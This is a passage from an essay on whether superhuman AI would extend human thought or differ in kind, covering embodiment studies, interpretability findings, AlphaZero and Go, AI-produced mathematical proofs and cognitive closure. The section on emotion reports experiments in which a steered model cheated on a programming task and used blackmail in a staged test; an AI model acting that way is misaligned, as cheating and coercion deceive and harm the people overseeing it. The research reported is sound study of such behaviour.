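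The models are also uneven within subjects. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* asks how a system that surpasses people at advanced mathematics can fail an elementary-school problem, or answer a question correctly in one wording and struggle with it in another. Such failures suggest that models often reach their answers in ways that people would not. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that a model's reasoning is tied to what it knows about a subject, whereas human reasoning is not. The card-selection experiments make the claim about human reasoning hard to accept, since people who can catch an under-age drinker usually fail the same puzzle when it is about vowels.

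### What text preserves of bodily experience

If models inherit concepts from human writing, researchers should be able to test which parts of those concepts come through. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023; final version 2025) compared human ratings of 4,442 words with ratings from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had learned only from text, and GPT-4, which had also learned from images. The ratings covered 18 qualities, from how good or bad a thing is to how much people experience it through their legs and feet. The table shows how closely each model's ratings correlated with human ones.

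| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | over 0.90 | over 0.90 |
| Emotion, salience and ease of imagining (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and movement (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Vision | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Foot and leg movement | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Text conveys valence almost completely, perhaps because writers show how they feel about nearly everything they mention. They have less reason to say which muscles they used. GPT-4's advantage was greatest for the qualities most closely related to vision, which suggests that the images helped, although the two models also differed in ways OpenAI had not disclosed. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, think such comparisons can help separate what people learn through language from what they learn through the senses.

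Text may contain more information about movement than the low scores suggest. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a later study in which models gave better sensorimotor ratings after further training on human ratings. Rating words is also a very different task from reasoning. A model that is poor at rating how words relate to foot movements can still be good at algebra, as one would expect if algebra does not depend on bodily experience.

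In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models what came to mind for 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". For "art", a person might mention a painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. The models gave more word associations than people did and mentioned fewer emotions and inner states. The correlation between the best model's answers and people's was only 0.37, while the expected correlation between two groups of people is about 0.97. Larger models did not reliably match people better, and the models' answers were much more similar to one another than to people's.

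When the researchers asked directly how strongly a word was related to emotion, colour, movement and so on, the best model reached 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people. The models therefore have much of the information but seldom produce it unprompted. They may handle abstract ideas without the bodily and emotional associations that people use. Alternatively, developers may have trained them to answer like a reference book, and the associations may affect their reasoning without appearing in the list.

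Systems that learn from text also need a great deal of it. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3, an early model, learned from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years. A neuroscientist quoted in Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *AI, embodiment and neuroscience* (2026) notes that people, by contrast, don't need vast amounts of data to learn language. Evolved senses and assumptions may explain how a child learns so much from so little data, even if a system with enough data can manage without them.

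### How models calculate and keep track of position

Researchers can examine the inside of a model to see whether it has copied a human method. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three language models add whole numbers using a kind of trigonometry. Each model represents a number as a point on a helix, a shape that combines a straight line with several circles. On one of these circles, neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart, so ten steps make a full turn. The number 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. They add up to 432 degrees, which is a full turn plus 72 degrees. That is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. A circle with a hundred steps can give the tens digit.

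Adding angles in this way relies on identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

When the researchers replaced part of a model's internal state with the point the helix predicted, the model still did most of the sums correctly, which suggests that it really uses this code.

No school teaches children to add like this, so the models probably did not copy the method from a textbook. The circle's ten steps do reflect the human habit of writing numbers in tens, which the models inherited. But small networks trained only on the arithmetic of remainders, without any human prose, also develop circular codes. The best explanation is that such codes suit the problem for networks of this type. This does not show whether human brains use anything similar.

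A second example looks more like biology. In many text files, lines break at a fixed width, so a model that predicts the text has to work out whether the next word will fit. It receives the text in chunks of different lengths, with no image of the line. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks its position in the line with a family of internal features. Each feature responds to a limited range of positions, much as a place cell responds to one part of a room. The ranges grow wider further along the line, as they do in the brain's representation of larger numbers. The model then compares its position with the line's width to estimate the space left.

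Human writers do not describe such a code, so here too the model is unlikely to have inherited it from them. The rat and the model may have converged on an efficient way to represent position, which would support Mok and Love's view that place-like codes can come from general learning. However, the resemblance should not be overstated, because any system that represents a smoothly changing quantity with overlapping ranges will look somewhat like a set of place cells.

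### Emotion inside a language model

Inheritance is a much better explanation for emotion. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotions such as fear and desperation, which become active when the emotion is relevant to the text. When researchers strengthened the representation of desperation, the model was more likely to cheat on a programming task and to use blackmail in a staged test. Strengthening the representation of calm had the opposite effect. Human stories often describe what desperate people do, so a system that predicts such stories has to learn how desperate people behave.

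Chlapanis and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale in Google's Gemma models. Strengthening features for the senses, inner states or social life made the models mention those things more often.

The Anthropic experiments are good evidence that a model's representations of emotion affect what it does. They do not show that the model feels anything, or that it needs these representations to solve an equation. Today's reasoning models also cannot show that a mind could do without valence in the sense of a computed value, because developers train them partly by reward, which strengthens whatever lines of thought lead to correct answers. But the models do reason well without values that evolved in a body.

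### Whether understanding needs something at stake

In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued that large language models already have human-level general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson of the same university, they hold that a general intelligence need not be perfect, master every subject, work like a human brain or surpass people. They judge machines as people judge one another, by increasingly demanding evidence. In their view, leading models have reached the levels of ordinary conversation and expert performance, including gold-medal results at olympiads, but not that of revolutionary discovery.

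Chen and his colleagues answer the objection that models have no bodies by pointing out that Stephen Hawking did physics while communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence requires the ability to move. It is less persuasive as evidence that intelligence doesn't need a body at all, because Hawking learned to walk and talk as other children do, and he kept his sight, hearing and feelings. The models themselves are better evidence for their position.

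In *AI and the human mind*, a reply also published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that people and models are not comparable black boxes. Engineers built the models to predict text, and he thinks this known mechanism explains their behaviour without invoking intelligence. But knowing what a system learned to do is different from knowing how it does it. Knowing that a model predicts text would not have let anyone foresee that it would add numbers on a helix. And if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely in terms of nerve cells, few people would conclude that humans are not intelligent.

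Others think that a system can understand only if something is at stake for it. *The Ontic-Epistemic Distinction* (2026), a master's thesis, draws on the philosopher Evan Thompson's idea that living things have standards of their own because things can go well or badly for them. It asks whether robust general intelligence might need internal states that are connected to the world through survival. Its examples include the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to conclude that B is A, and low scores on novel tests such as ARC-AGI. Astra's results suggest that the low ARC scores were a temporary weakness.

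According to UCLA Health, Akila Kadambi, Antonio Damasio and colleagues write in the journal *Neuron* that AI lacks "internal embodiment", meaning a body that acts in the world combined with awareness of that body's states, such as fatigue or need. The University of Southern California's Chan division says they argue that the need to keep the body stable naturally restrains what animals do, and that a similar mechanism could make AI safer. This argument is mainly about motives and conduct, so a system without such restraint could still be very good at proving theorems.

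Part of the disagreement is about the word "understand". *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a framework in which the same machine can understand by some accounts but not by others, such as those requiring a good internal model of the world. If understanding means having something to lose, no test score can show that a model understands. But then a lack of understanding would not predict failure at any particular problem, so saying that a model lacks it would no longer be a claim about what the model can work out. Kadambi and her colleagues want engineers to build functional analogues of bodily states into AI. If a program that monitored its own energy and errors would be enough, then what matters is the function of those states, which a machine could perform without being alive.

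## Whether people can follow superhuman results in games and mathematics

AI systems have begun to find chess moves and mathematical proofs that no person had found. Experts' attempts to understand them provide evidence about the difference view, which holds that some superhuman results would stay beyond people whatever help they had. If experts can learn the ideas, the machine found something that people had missed but could understand, which the extension view can account for. Failure is harder to interpret, because an expert who doesn't understand a result may have had a poor explanation or too little time. Teaching would have to fail many times to suggest a permanent limit, which philosophers call cognitive closure.

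### What AlphaZero knew about chess

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in the network, although nobody had put them there. AlphaZero and humans had arrived at many of the same ideas, presumably because those ideas help to win games.

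The resemblance may not extend to every layer of such a network. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another program of grandmaster strength. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, in its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the program's strength, and they call the representations there "alien". But the deeper layers might hold the same concepts in a form their method misses, and an idea that is hard to detect in a network could still be easy for people to learn from examples.

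Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether people could learn such ideas. They treated a concept as a weighted sum of some of the thousands of numbers that AlphaZero's network computes for each position. To find one, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for a weighted sum of as few of these numbers as possible that was higher all along the preferred line than along the others. If AlphaZero had chosen a line because the line freed its pieces, for example, the sum might track how freely the pieces could move. For plans that avoid something, they looked for a sum that was lower along the preferred line.

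To find sophisticated concepts, the researchers used positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then discarded any concept that they could not teach to another machine. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the concept's test positions. After training on some positions that illustrated the concept, it improved much more on new ones than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

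The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's and grandmasters' games through the network to find out which concepts were new. In one layer, the positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent ways, compared with 7,857 for those from human games, a rough sign that AlphaZero's play contained something the human games lacked. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games.

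The teaching stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, and the novelty stage removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. Many candidates were probably well known already or applied to only one position, so the first figure does not show that nearly all of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable. But the teaching stage would also have removed any idea that no student could learn from examples, and the method missed any concept that a simple weighted sum cannot capture. The grandmasters therefore never saw the ideas that would have been the best evidence for the difference view.

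### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part, all of whom hold or have held world championship titles. Each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept, without being told what the concepts were. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
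|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a good central square at once. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king, so a few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead. If the pawn had not advanced, White would be losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its puzzles beforehand and two out of four afterwards.

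Every step in that plan uses an idea that chess players already have, such as provoking a weakness or sacrificing a piece. The combination was new, and one grandmaster called a related plan "not natural". Schut and colleagues suggest that human players have firm habits about which ideas suit which positions, while AlphaZero gives less weight to the value of its pieces and switches more readily between sides of the board. If so, people lacked these concepts but could learn them.

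The scores are encouraging, but luck may have contributed. The players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant. A cruder test gives weaker evidence. If the scores on the ten concepts that changed had each been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about one time in 18. The new puzzles may also have been easier, although the researchers divided them at random.

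The grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves. The machine students had a comparison group that trained on random positions, but the grandmasters did not. The researchers think players this strong already look for unusual moves routinely, which is plausible but untested. They also admit that it is not obvious what the puzzles for a single concept have in common, so the grandmasters may have learned to use an idea that neither they nor the researchers could put into words.

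The lessons also did not make anyone play like AlphaZero. A grandmaster who has learned to consider the queen sacrifice still has to work out whether it succeeds, and, as LeCun points out, people lack the memory to search like a computer. The extension view allows for this gap in capacity.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Evidence from Go covers far more people. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol with moves that surprised him and the commentators, and other superhuman programs followed within about a year. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021.

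Researchers used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate each player's chance of winning after the move they played and after the move the program would have chosen. If the program's move gave a 55 per cent chance and the player's gave 50 per cent, the player's move scored 95 out of 100. The quality of human moves changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

Players also became more original. In each game, the researchers found the first move that produced a sequence nobody in their records had played before. After the programs appeared, that move tended to come earlier. Before the programs appeared, these new moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, on average. Afterward the gap was only about 0.09, even though the other moves had also improved by about 0.60 points. These differences are small for a single move, but they can add up, since each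 player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves.

Professionals could have got these results by memorising the programs' moves without understanding them. Shin and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this is the whole explanation. About 60 per cent of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99 per cent of games are unique by move 21. Players also responded better just after an opponent departed from the program's recommendations, when a memorised sequence would no longer help. When the researchers added 600,000 of the program's moves to the historical record, as though the program had played them first, the rise in human originality hardly changed.

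The study does not prove that the programs caused the improvement, though the timing makes it likely. KataGo may also favour the style of play that professionals picked up from similar programs. Still, the results are hard to explain unless players learned something they could apply to new positions. They did not learn everything behind the programs' play, and average scores do not show whether the rest was too difficult in principle or only required too much calculation.

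Go and chess are also unusually well suited to this sort of learning because a player who doubts a strange move can play on and see who wins. If a superhuman adviser had a strange idea about how to run a school system, people might wait decades for the results and then disagree about whether they were good. They could reject a sound idea they were capable of understanding, or accept a bad one.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

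The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow obeying these equations can break down, with the speed at some point in the fluid growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an unreleased AI system had proved that this can happen.

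In the proof, a fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand, spinning faster as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite. Several terms in the equations become enormous but cancel one another almost exactly, so the force stays smooth.

About 10,000 copies of the model worked together and found the proof in 88 hours, sending one another 2.7 million messages. Reading one message every ten seconds, without sleep, would take a person about ten months. In that sense, people can't follow how the system found the proof. But the proof itself is a separate document, and few mathematicians would want to read every failed attempt behind a human proof either.

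Its central strategy seems to have been familiar to specialists. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that it relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had layered infinitely many well-behaved flows to produce one that breaks down. Their method needed a force that was not smooth, which the prize rules do not allow, and the AI system apparently found a way round this. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

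This looks like an advance that people can at least relate to ideas they know. It is weaker evidence about minds unlike ours than the chess study is, because the model had learned from human mathematics and could consult a stored copy of the internet, whereas AlphaZero learned without human games. There is also a dispute about how much people contributed to the result. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, has suggested that OpenAI's system may have drawn on their unpublished work. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI denies this.

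### Checking a proof and understanding it

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove. If it left out the requirement that the force be smooth, for example, Lean could correctly verify a much less interesting theorem. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported shortly after the announcement that nobody had independently verified the proof and the Clay Institute had not accepted it.

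People can check every step of a proof without learning why the result is true. For example, the sum of the first *n* odd numbers is always *n*²: 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. One proof shows that the rule holds for the first odd number, and that if the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², adding the next one gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which is (*n* + 1)². Someone can check this and still wonder why the sums are squares. A drawing shows why. Adding a row along the top and a column down one side of a three-by-three square of dots, including the corner, takes seven dots, the next odd number, and makes a four-by-four square. The drawing also suggests trying something similar with cubes.

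A good test of understanding is whether someone can apply an idea to a new problem, as the grandmasters had to. A mathematician who understood the Navier–Stokes proof should be able to explain where it needs the outside force and what would go wrong without one, and Lean's verification of the proof doesn't help with either question.

Some mathematical proofs were hard to understand long before language models existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Many mathematicians disliked the proof because it gave them no simple reason why four colours should be enough. Georges Gonthier verified the theorem with a proof-checking program in 2005, which removed doubts about errors but still gave no simple reason. When Thomas Hales proved in 1998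 that the usual way of stacking oranges is the densest possible, the referees spent years checking the proof and could say only that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales then led a project that completed a formal check in 2014.

People have also written unmanageably long proofs without AI. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra, and it fills more than 10,000 pages. Specialists understand the parts, but hardly anyone has mastered the whole. An AI proof that no single person can take in would therefore not, by itself, be evidence of a different kind of thought. A proof whose parts specialists could not understand even after years of trying would be stronger evidence.

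By this standard, the Navier–Stokes proof may be easier to follow than some human work on the same subject. Quanta Magazine reports that the leading approach to these equations had come to depend on computer simulations with carefully controlled errors. Martínez-Zoroa's method doesn't use computers, and OpenAI describes its proof as analytical.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results the company thought significant. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

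One manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the function's important zeros have a real part of exactly one-half. The manuscript claims the weaker result that none has a real part above seven-eighths. Mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person who proved this would get "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics.

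Most of the checking of OpenAI's results has yet to be done. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports, citing Retraction Watch, that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says the company found the issues in an internal audit, and that a representative said about half the results had been published without full verification. Many of the others come with proofs in Lean. The independent panel of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the findings.

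There is even less evidence about whether people can understand them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". This was one reader's reaction within days of publication, and it could mean that the ideas are foreign to him or that the paper is badly written.

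Buckmaster's experience suggests that bad writing explains at least some of the trouble. He called the first proof that an AI model produced for his project with Alpöge "the most horrendous I have ever read". By the time news of their progress leaked, the two had a version verified in Lean and were working on a more elegant account. They then rushed out three papers, and he apologised for one of them, calling it "AI slop". Mathematicians can evidently find the first version of an argument unpleasant to read and still expect to make it clear. OpenAI has promised workshops and better explanations, and we would learn much more from a few years of such work than from the first week's reactions.

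Mathematicians may already have understood an earlier result well enough to use it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the disproof has already inspired further work, though so far this is the company's own claim. If mathematicians have extended the idea themselves, they must have understood a good deal of it.

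People also posed all these problems, in terms they already understood. An AI system that chose its own problems might develop mathematics in which even the questions were hard for people to follow, and the 722 manuscripts do not test that.

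## Arguments over whether superhuman intelligence would extend human thought or differ in kind

Minds far beyond ours do not exist yet, so theorists argue about them from principle and by comparison with people and animals. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could surpass the human one. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the book, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice can't, even if it is no faster than people at the tasks they can do.

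Greater speed easily fits the view that superhuman intelligence would extend human thought. Electronic components can work about ten million times as fast as nerve cells. Fast components alone do not guarantee an equally fast mind. But if a whole mind ran that much faster, it would do a year's work in about three seconds, and people could still study the result afterwards.

The extension view also covers collectives, since companies and scientific fields already solve problems that no member could solve alone. Copies of the system that produced the Navier–Stokes proof together did about a century of one copy's work in under four days. But larger collectives do not always achieve proportionally more. A commenter on the guide who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, recalls that the first important experiments needed little more than a flake with a few wires attached. Within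 years, a publishable experiment needed a stack of perfectly clean layers, and adding researchers could not bring back the easy discoveries.

The two views disagree about the quality of intelligence. Bostrom compares a quality superintelligence's advantage over humans to the advantage humans have over other animals, or that people with a particular mental ability have over people without it. But he accepts that a person could carry out any computation by hand, very slowly, so a quality superintelligence might be an extremely fast one.

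He argues that each form could eventually build the others. If so, a machine that began as a faster human mind might design a successor that thought quite differently. The extension view could then be true of the first superintelligence but not of later ones.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that can be explained. The forum post *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have for centuries. He thinks that claiming people lack something no machine could supply amounts to claiming that the world is not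 explicable, which he considers no better than believing in the myth of Persephone.

The second half of this reply is weak because a result could have a natural explanation that some minds can grasp and others can't. Quantum theory, for example, is not supernatural just because chimpanzees can't learn it. Deutsch believes people have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees have not. On his account, a mind that can create explanations at all can create any explanation, and a true AI would also be a "person" in this sense. But he calls this last point a guess, and he concedes there could be levels in between.

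Turing's universal machine guarantees only that a person can carry out the steps of a computation, which does not settle the matter. One commenter says that with an endless notebook and enough time he could compute a value of the Ackermann function, whose values grow enormously fast, and still have no idea what the answer meant. Another replies that Deutsch never equated computing with understanding. That defence is fair, but it means Turing's theorem does not support Deutsch's claim about understanding. The success of science is some evidence for the claim, but it is hard to know how much, because people can't list the things they have been unable to think of.

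On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host asked Deutsch whether people who could never explain quantum computing refute the theory. Deutsch answered that brain damage can leave someone with faulty hardware, but that if 24 per cent of people can't do some ordinary task, the cause must be their software, meaning ideas and skills they could in principle acquire. He may be right about that task, but a very common limit can still come from hardware, as with people's inability to hear a bat's highest calls, which no teaching can change.

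### How long an explanation could be

Deutsch's claim allows for unlimited time, which no person has. A mathematician who absorbed ten pages of an unfamiliar proof a day, 250 days a year, would get through 2,500 pages a year.

| Length of the explanation | Time to read it |
|---|---|
| 100 pages | 10 working days |
| 10,000 pages | 4 years |
| 125,000 pages | 50 years |
| 1 million pages | 400 years |
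| 1 billion pages | 400,000 years |

The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, at more than 10,000 pages, would take her over four years to read. An explanation of 125,000 pages would take her whole career. Reading ten times as fast would let her finish a million-page explanation but not a billion-page one. Eight mathematicians could also split the million pages equally, but none of them would then know the whole explanation. Someone might find a shorter explanation, but one may not exist.

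People may never understand an idea that they could understand in principle. This doesn't show that superhuman intelligence would differ in kind from human intelligence, because a mathematician who needed 400 years to understand an idea would have the same kind of mind as one who needed four.

Memory is a more serious obstacle. By the last page, the reader will have forgotten most of the early ones. Her notes will help only if she knows what to look up and can think about it when she finds it. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), Stephen Wolfram estimates that adults can keep only about five to seven "chunks" in mind at once. Seven items form 21 pairs, and thirty form 435. People usually cope by grouping items, as a chess player sees a familiar formation instead of eight separate pieces. If an important result depended on thirty ideas that nobody could group, more reading time might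 not help. This seems to me the most plausible way for a limit on size to become a difference in kind, but nobody has shown that such results exist.

*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) claims that some machine strategies could be beyond human understanding. It argues that to understand a strategy, a person has to break it into steps simple enough for a human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. If a strategy can't be compressed, no such chain of steps exists, and people can check that it works without ever knowing why. The argument needs revising, because every computation consists of tiny steps that a person could follow. The difficulty must be that there are too many steps, or that together they don't form an idea.

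The paper also concludes that as predictions approach the greatest possible accuracy, they must become harder for people to interpret. Kepler's ellipses are a counterexample to any general rule that more accurate predictions are harder to interpret. They predicted the positions of the planets better than the older systems of circles upon circles, and they are easier to explain. The paper's own example is Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as decisive. Professional play improved in the following years.

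### Larger brains and better tools

Wolfram, a physicist, asks what a brain would gain if it had many more nerve cells but kept the same general design. He starts from the idea, which he calls computational irreducibility, that for many processes the only general way to find out what will happen is to follow every step. Brains depend on the exceptions, which he calls "pockets of reducibility". For example, a person can predict where a stone will land without tracking its atoms. A concept such as "rock" is similarly useful because it leaves out nearly all the detail.

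A larger brain could presumably hold more concepts. Wolfram estimates that a human language has about 30,000 common words, whereas a neural network can easily have millions of internal groupings, most of which no word describes. With more words, speakers would need fewer nested phrases, though their language might become more rigid, as technical jargon often is. With more working memory, they could follow more deeply nested sentences. A larger brain could also learn enough subjects to notice analogies between distant ones, which Wolfram thinks might put it beyond people "in a fundamental way".

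No brain, however large, could skip to the outcome of an irreducible computation. A superintelligence, like a human, would have to work through the steps or have a computer do it.

Wolfram's experience mostly favours the view that superhuman intelligence would extend human thought. He reports that once he understands a very abstract idea, it seldom feels different in structure from other ideas. His programming language has an instruction called NestList, which applies any operation repeatedly. For example, doubling from 3 gives 3, 6, 12, 24 and so on. People often need months or years of particular cases before they can think in such general terms, but then they may pick up the general idea quickly. Some ideas in the language once seemed obscure, but people now need only education to understand them.

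He also expects that larger minds would have abstractions to which people are "basically blind", and that they could give us only a rough version of these, as an adult might to a five-year-old. His essay therefore supports the extension view for many new concepts but allows that the difference view may be right about others. Both expectations are informed guesses based on his experience as a designer and on what happened as neural networks grew.

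People have already passed many evolved limits with writing, mathematics and machines, but some of these tools add to understanding and others replace it. Working through algebra on paper helps a student see why a solution is correct. According to Wolfram, people never managed to control a quadcopter's four rotors until digital controllers did most of the controlling. The pilot now decides where to fly without learning how to balance the rotors. If a superintelligence gave people cures and machines in the same way, they could do much more without understanding more.

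### Cognitive closure

In the 1970s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished between problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one that requires turning right at every prime-numbered junction. Chomsky thought that people must have limits too, because the inborn structure that lets a child learn a human language quickly would make some other conceivable languages very hard to learn. Fodor argued similarly in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that if a mind's structure restricts which hypotheses it can form, it may be unable to form some true ones.

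In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn applied this idea to consciousness. He argued that people know their experiences only through introspection and brains only through the senses, so they have no way to form the concept that would explain how brains produce experiences. He described people as "cognitively closed" to this explanation, though he held that it is a natural one.

*The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine* (2025) notes that McGinn's limit is an accident of evolution, so a different history might have produced a creature that could understand consciousness. An AI might then understand it too, as the difference view would predict. But the paper itself argues that the limit applies to every mind, because no mind can explain its most basic representations in terms of what it builds from them. If so, a superintelligence would understand consciousness no better than we do. A limit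 on human thought therefore supports the difference view only if some other mind could be free of it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied to Fodor and Chomsky in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He argued that a monkey can't understand what an electron is, but it is never puzzled because it can't understand the question either. People do understand questions about consciousness and free will. They can also understand an unlimited number of sentences, presumably including those in a book that contained the answers. This shows that people are not in the monkey's position on the questions they can ask, but they still might not understand the book, because a reader can follow every sentence of a long proof and miss the idea. Dennett's reply also doesn't cover questions that people can't ask, if there are any.

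In 2017, Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry made a different reply to McGinn, arguing that people may be able to state, test and use a true theory that they cannot imagine. For example, a square with sides of length 1 has a diagonal of √2, and a cube with sides of the same length has a diagonal of √3. By the same rule, a four-dimensional cube has a diagonal of √4, which is 2. Nobody can picture that cube, but anyone who knows the rule can calculate its diagonal and use the result in further problems.

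This is a good reason not to conclude that a problem is beyond human understanding just because it baffles us. McGinn's evidence is mostly that no physical explanation of consciousness seems to make sense, but quantum theory didn't seem to make sense to many physicists either. Calculating with four dimensions may not be the same as understanding them, but mathematicians have also solved new problems in four dimensions, so they understand them quite well if the test is whether they can apply an idea elsewhere.

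### People as the apes

Brain cell counts give some support to Rees's comparison with chimpanzees. By that measure, a human brain is roughly a scaled-up primate brain, yet people discovered quantum theory and no chimpanzee can learn it. If a moderate increase in size made so much difference, a much larger increase might make as much difference again.

The main objection to the comparison with apes is that apes lack language. Nobody can explain quantum theory to a chimpanzee because a chimpanzee cannot understand an explanation of anything. A person could ask a superintelligence for examples, raise objections and return with more questions, so people would be more like pupils with an exceptionally good teacher.

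The comparison is also between a single ape and a person who has inherited thousands of years of culture. Toddlers do no better than chimpanzees on physical problems, though they are much better at learning from others. Bostrom replies that even isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have skills far beyond those of apes, which he attributes largely to better brains. But Henrich would say that those skills are the product of many generations of copying. The human case is evidence that one change, the ability to build on what others have learned, had enormous consequences, but it doesn't show whether there is another such change to be made beyond human intelligence.

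But language alone may not be enough. One of Deutsch's critics on the forum points out that in kindergarten he could probably have learned to manipulate the symbols of elementary logic without knowing why, but nobody could have explained to him what group theory implies about semiconductors. He did understand it when he grew up, so the example shows only that a mind with language may not yet be ready for an idea.

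The same critic thinks he could come to understand anything if engineers slowly added to his brain, but that he could not then return and explain it to his present self. If such a person counts as human under the extension view, the view becomes much easier to defend but implies much less about what people with ordinary brains could understand.

### A sense for code

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, wrote that humans "are not good examples of minds-in-general". He thought human reasoning relies on senses that evolved for other purposes, partly because those senses already existed. Evolution cannot plan ahead, so it tends to reuse old circuits for new tasks where an engineer might build a separate part.

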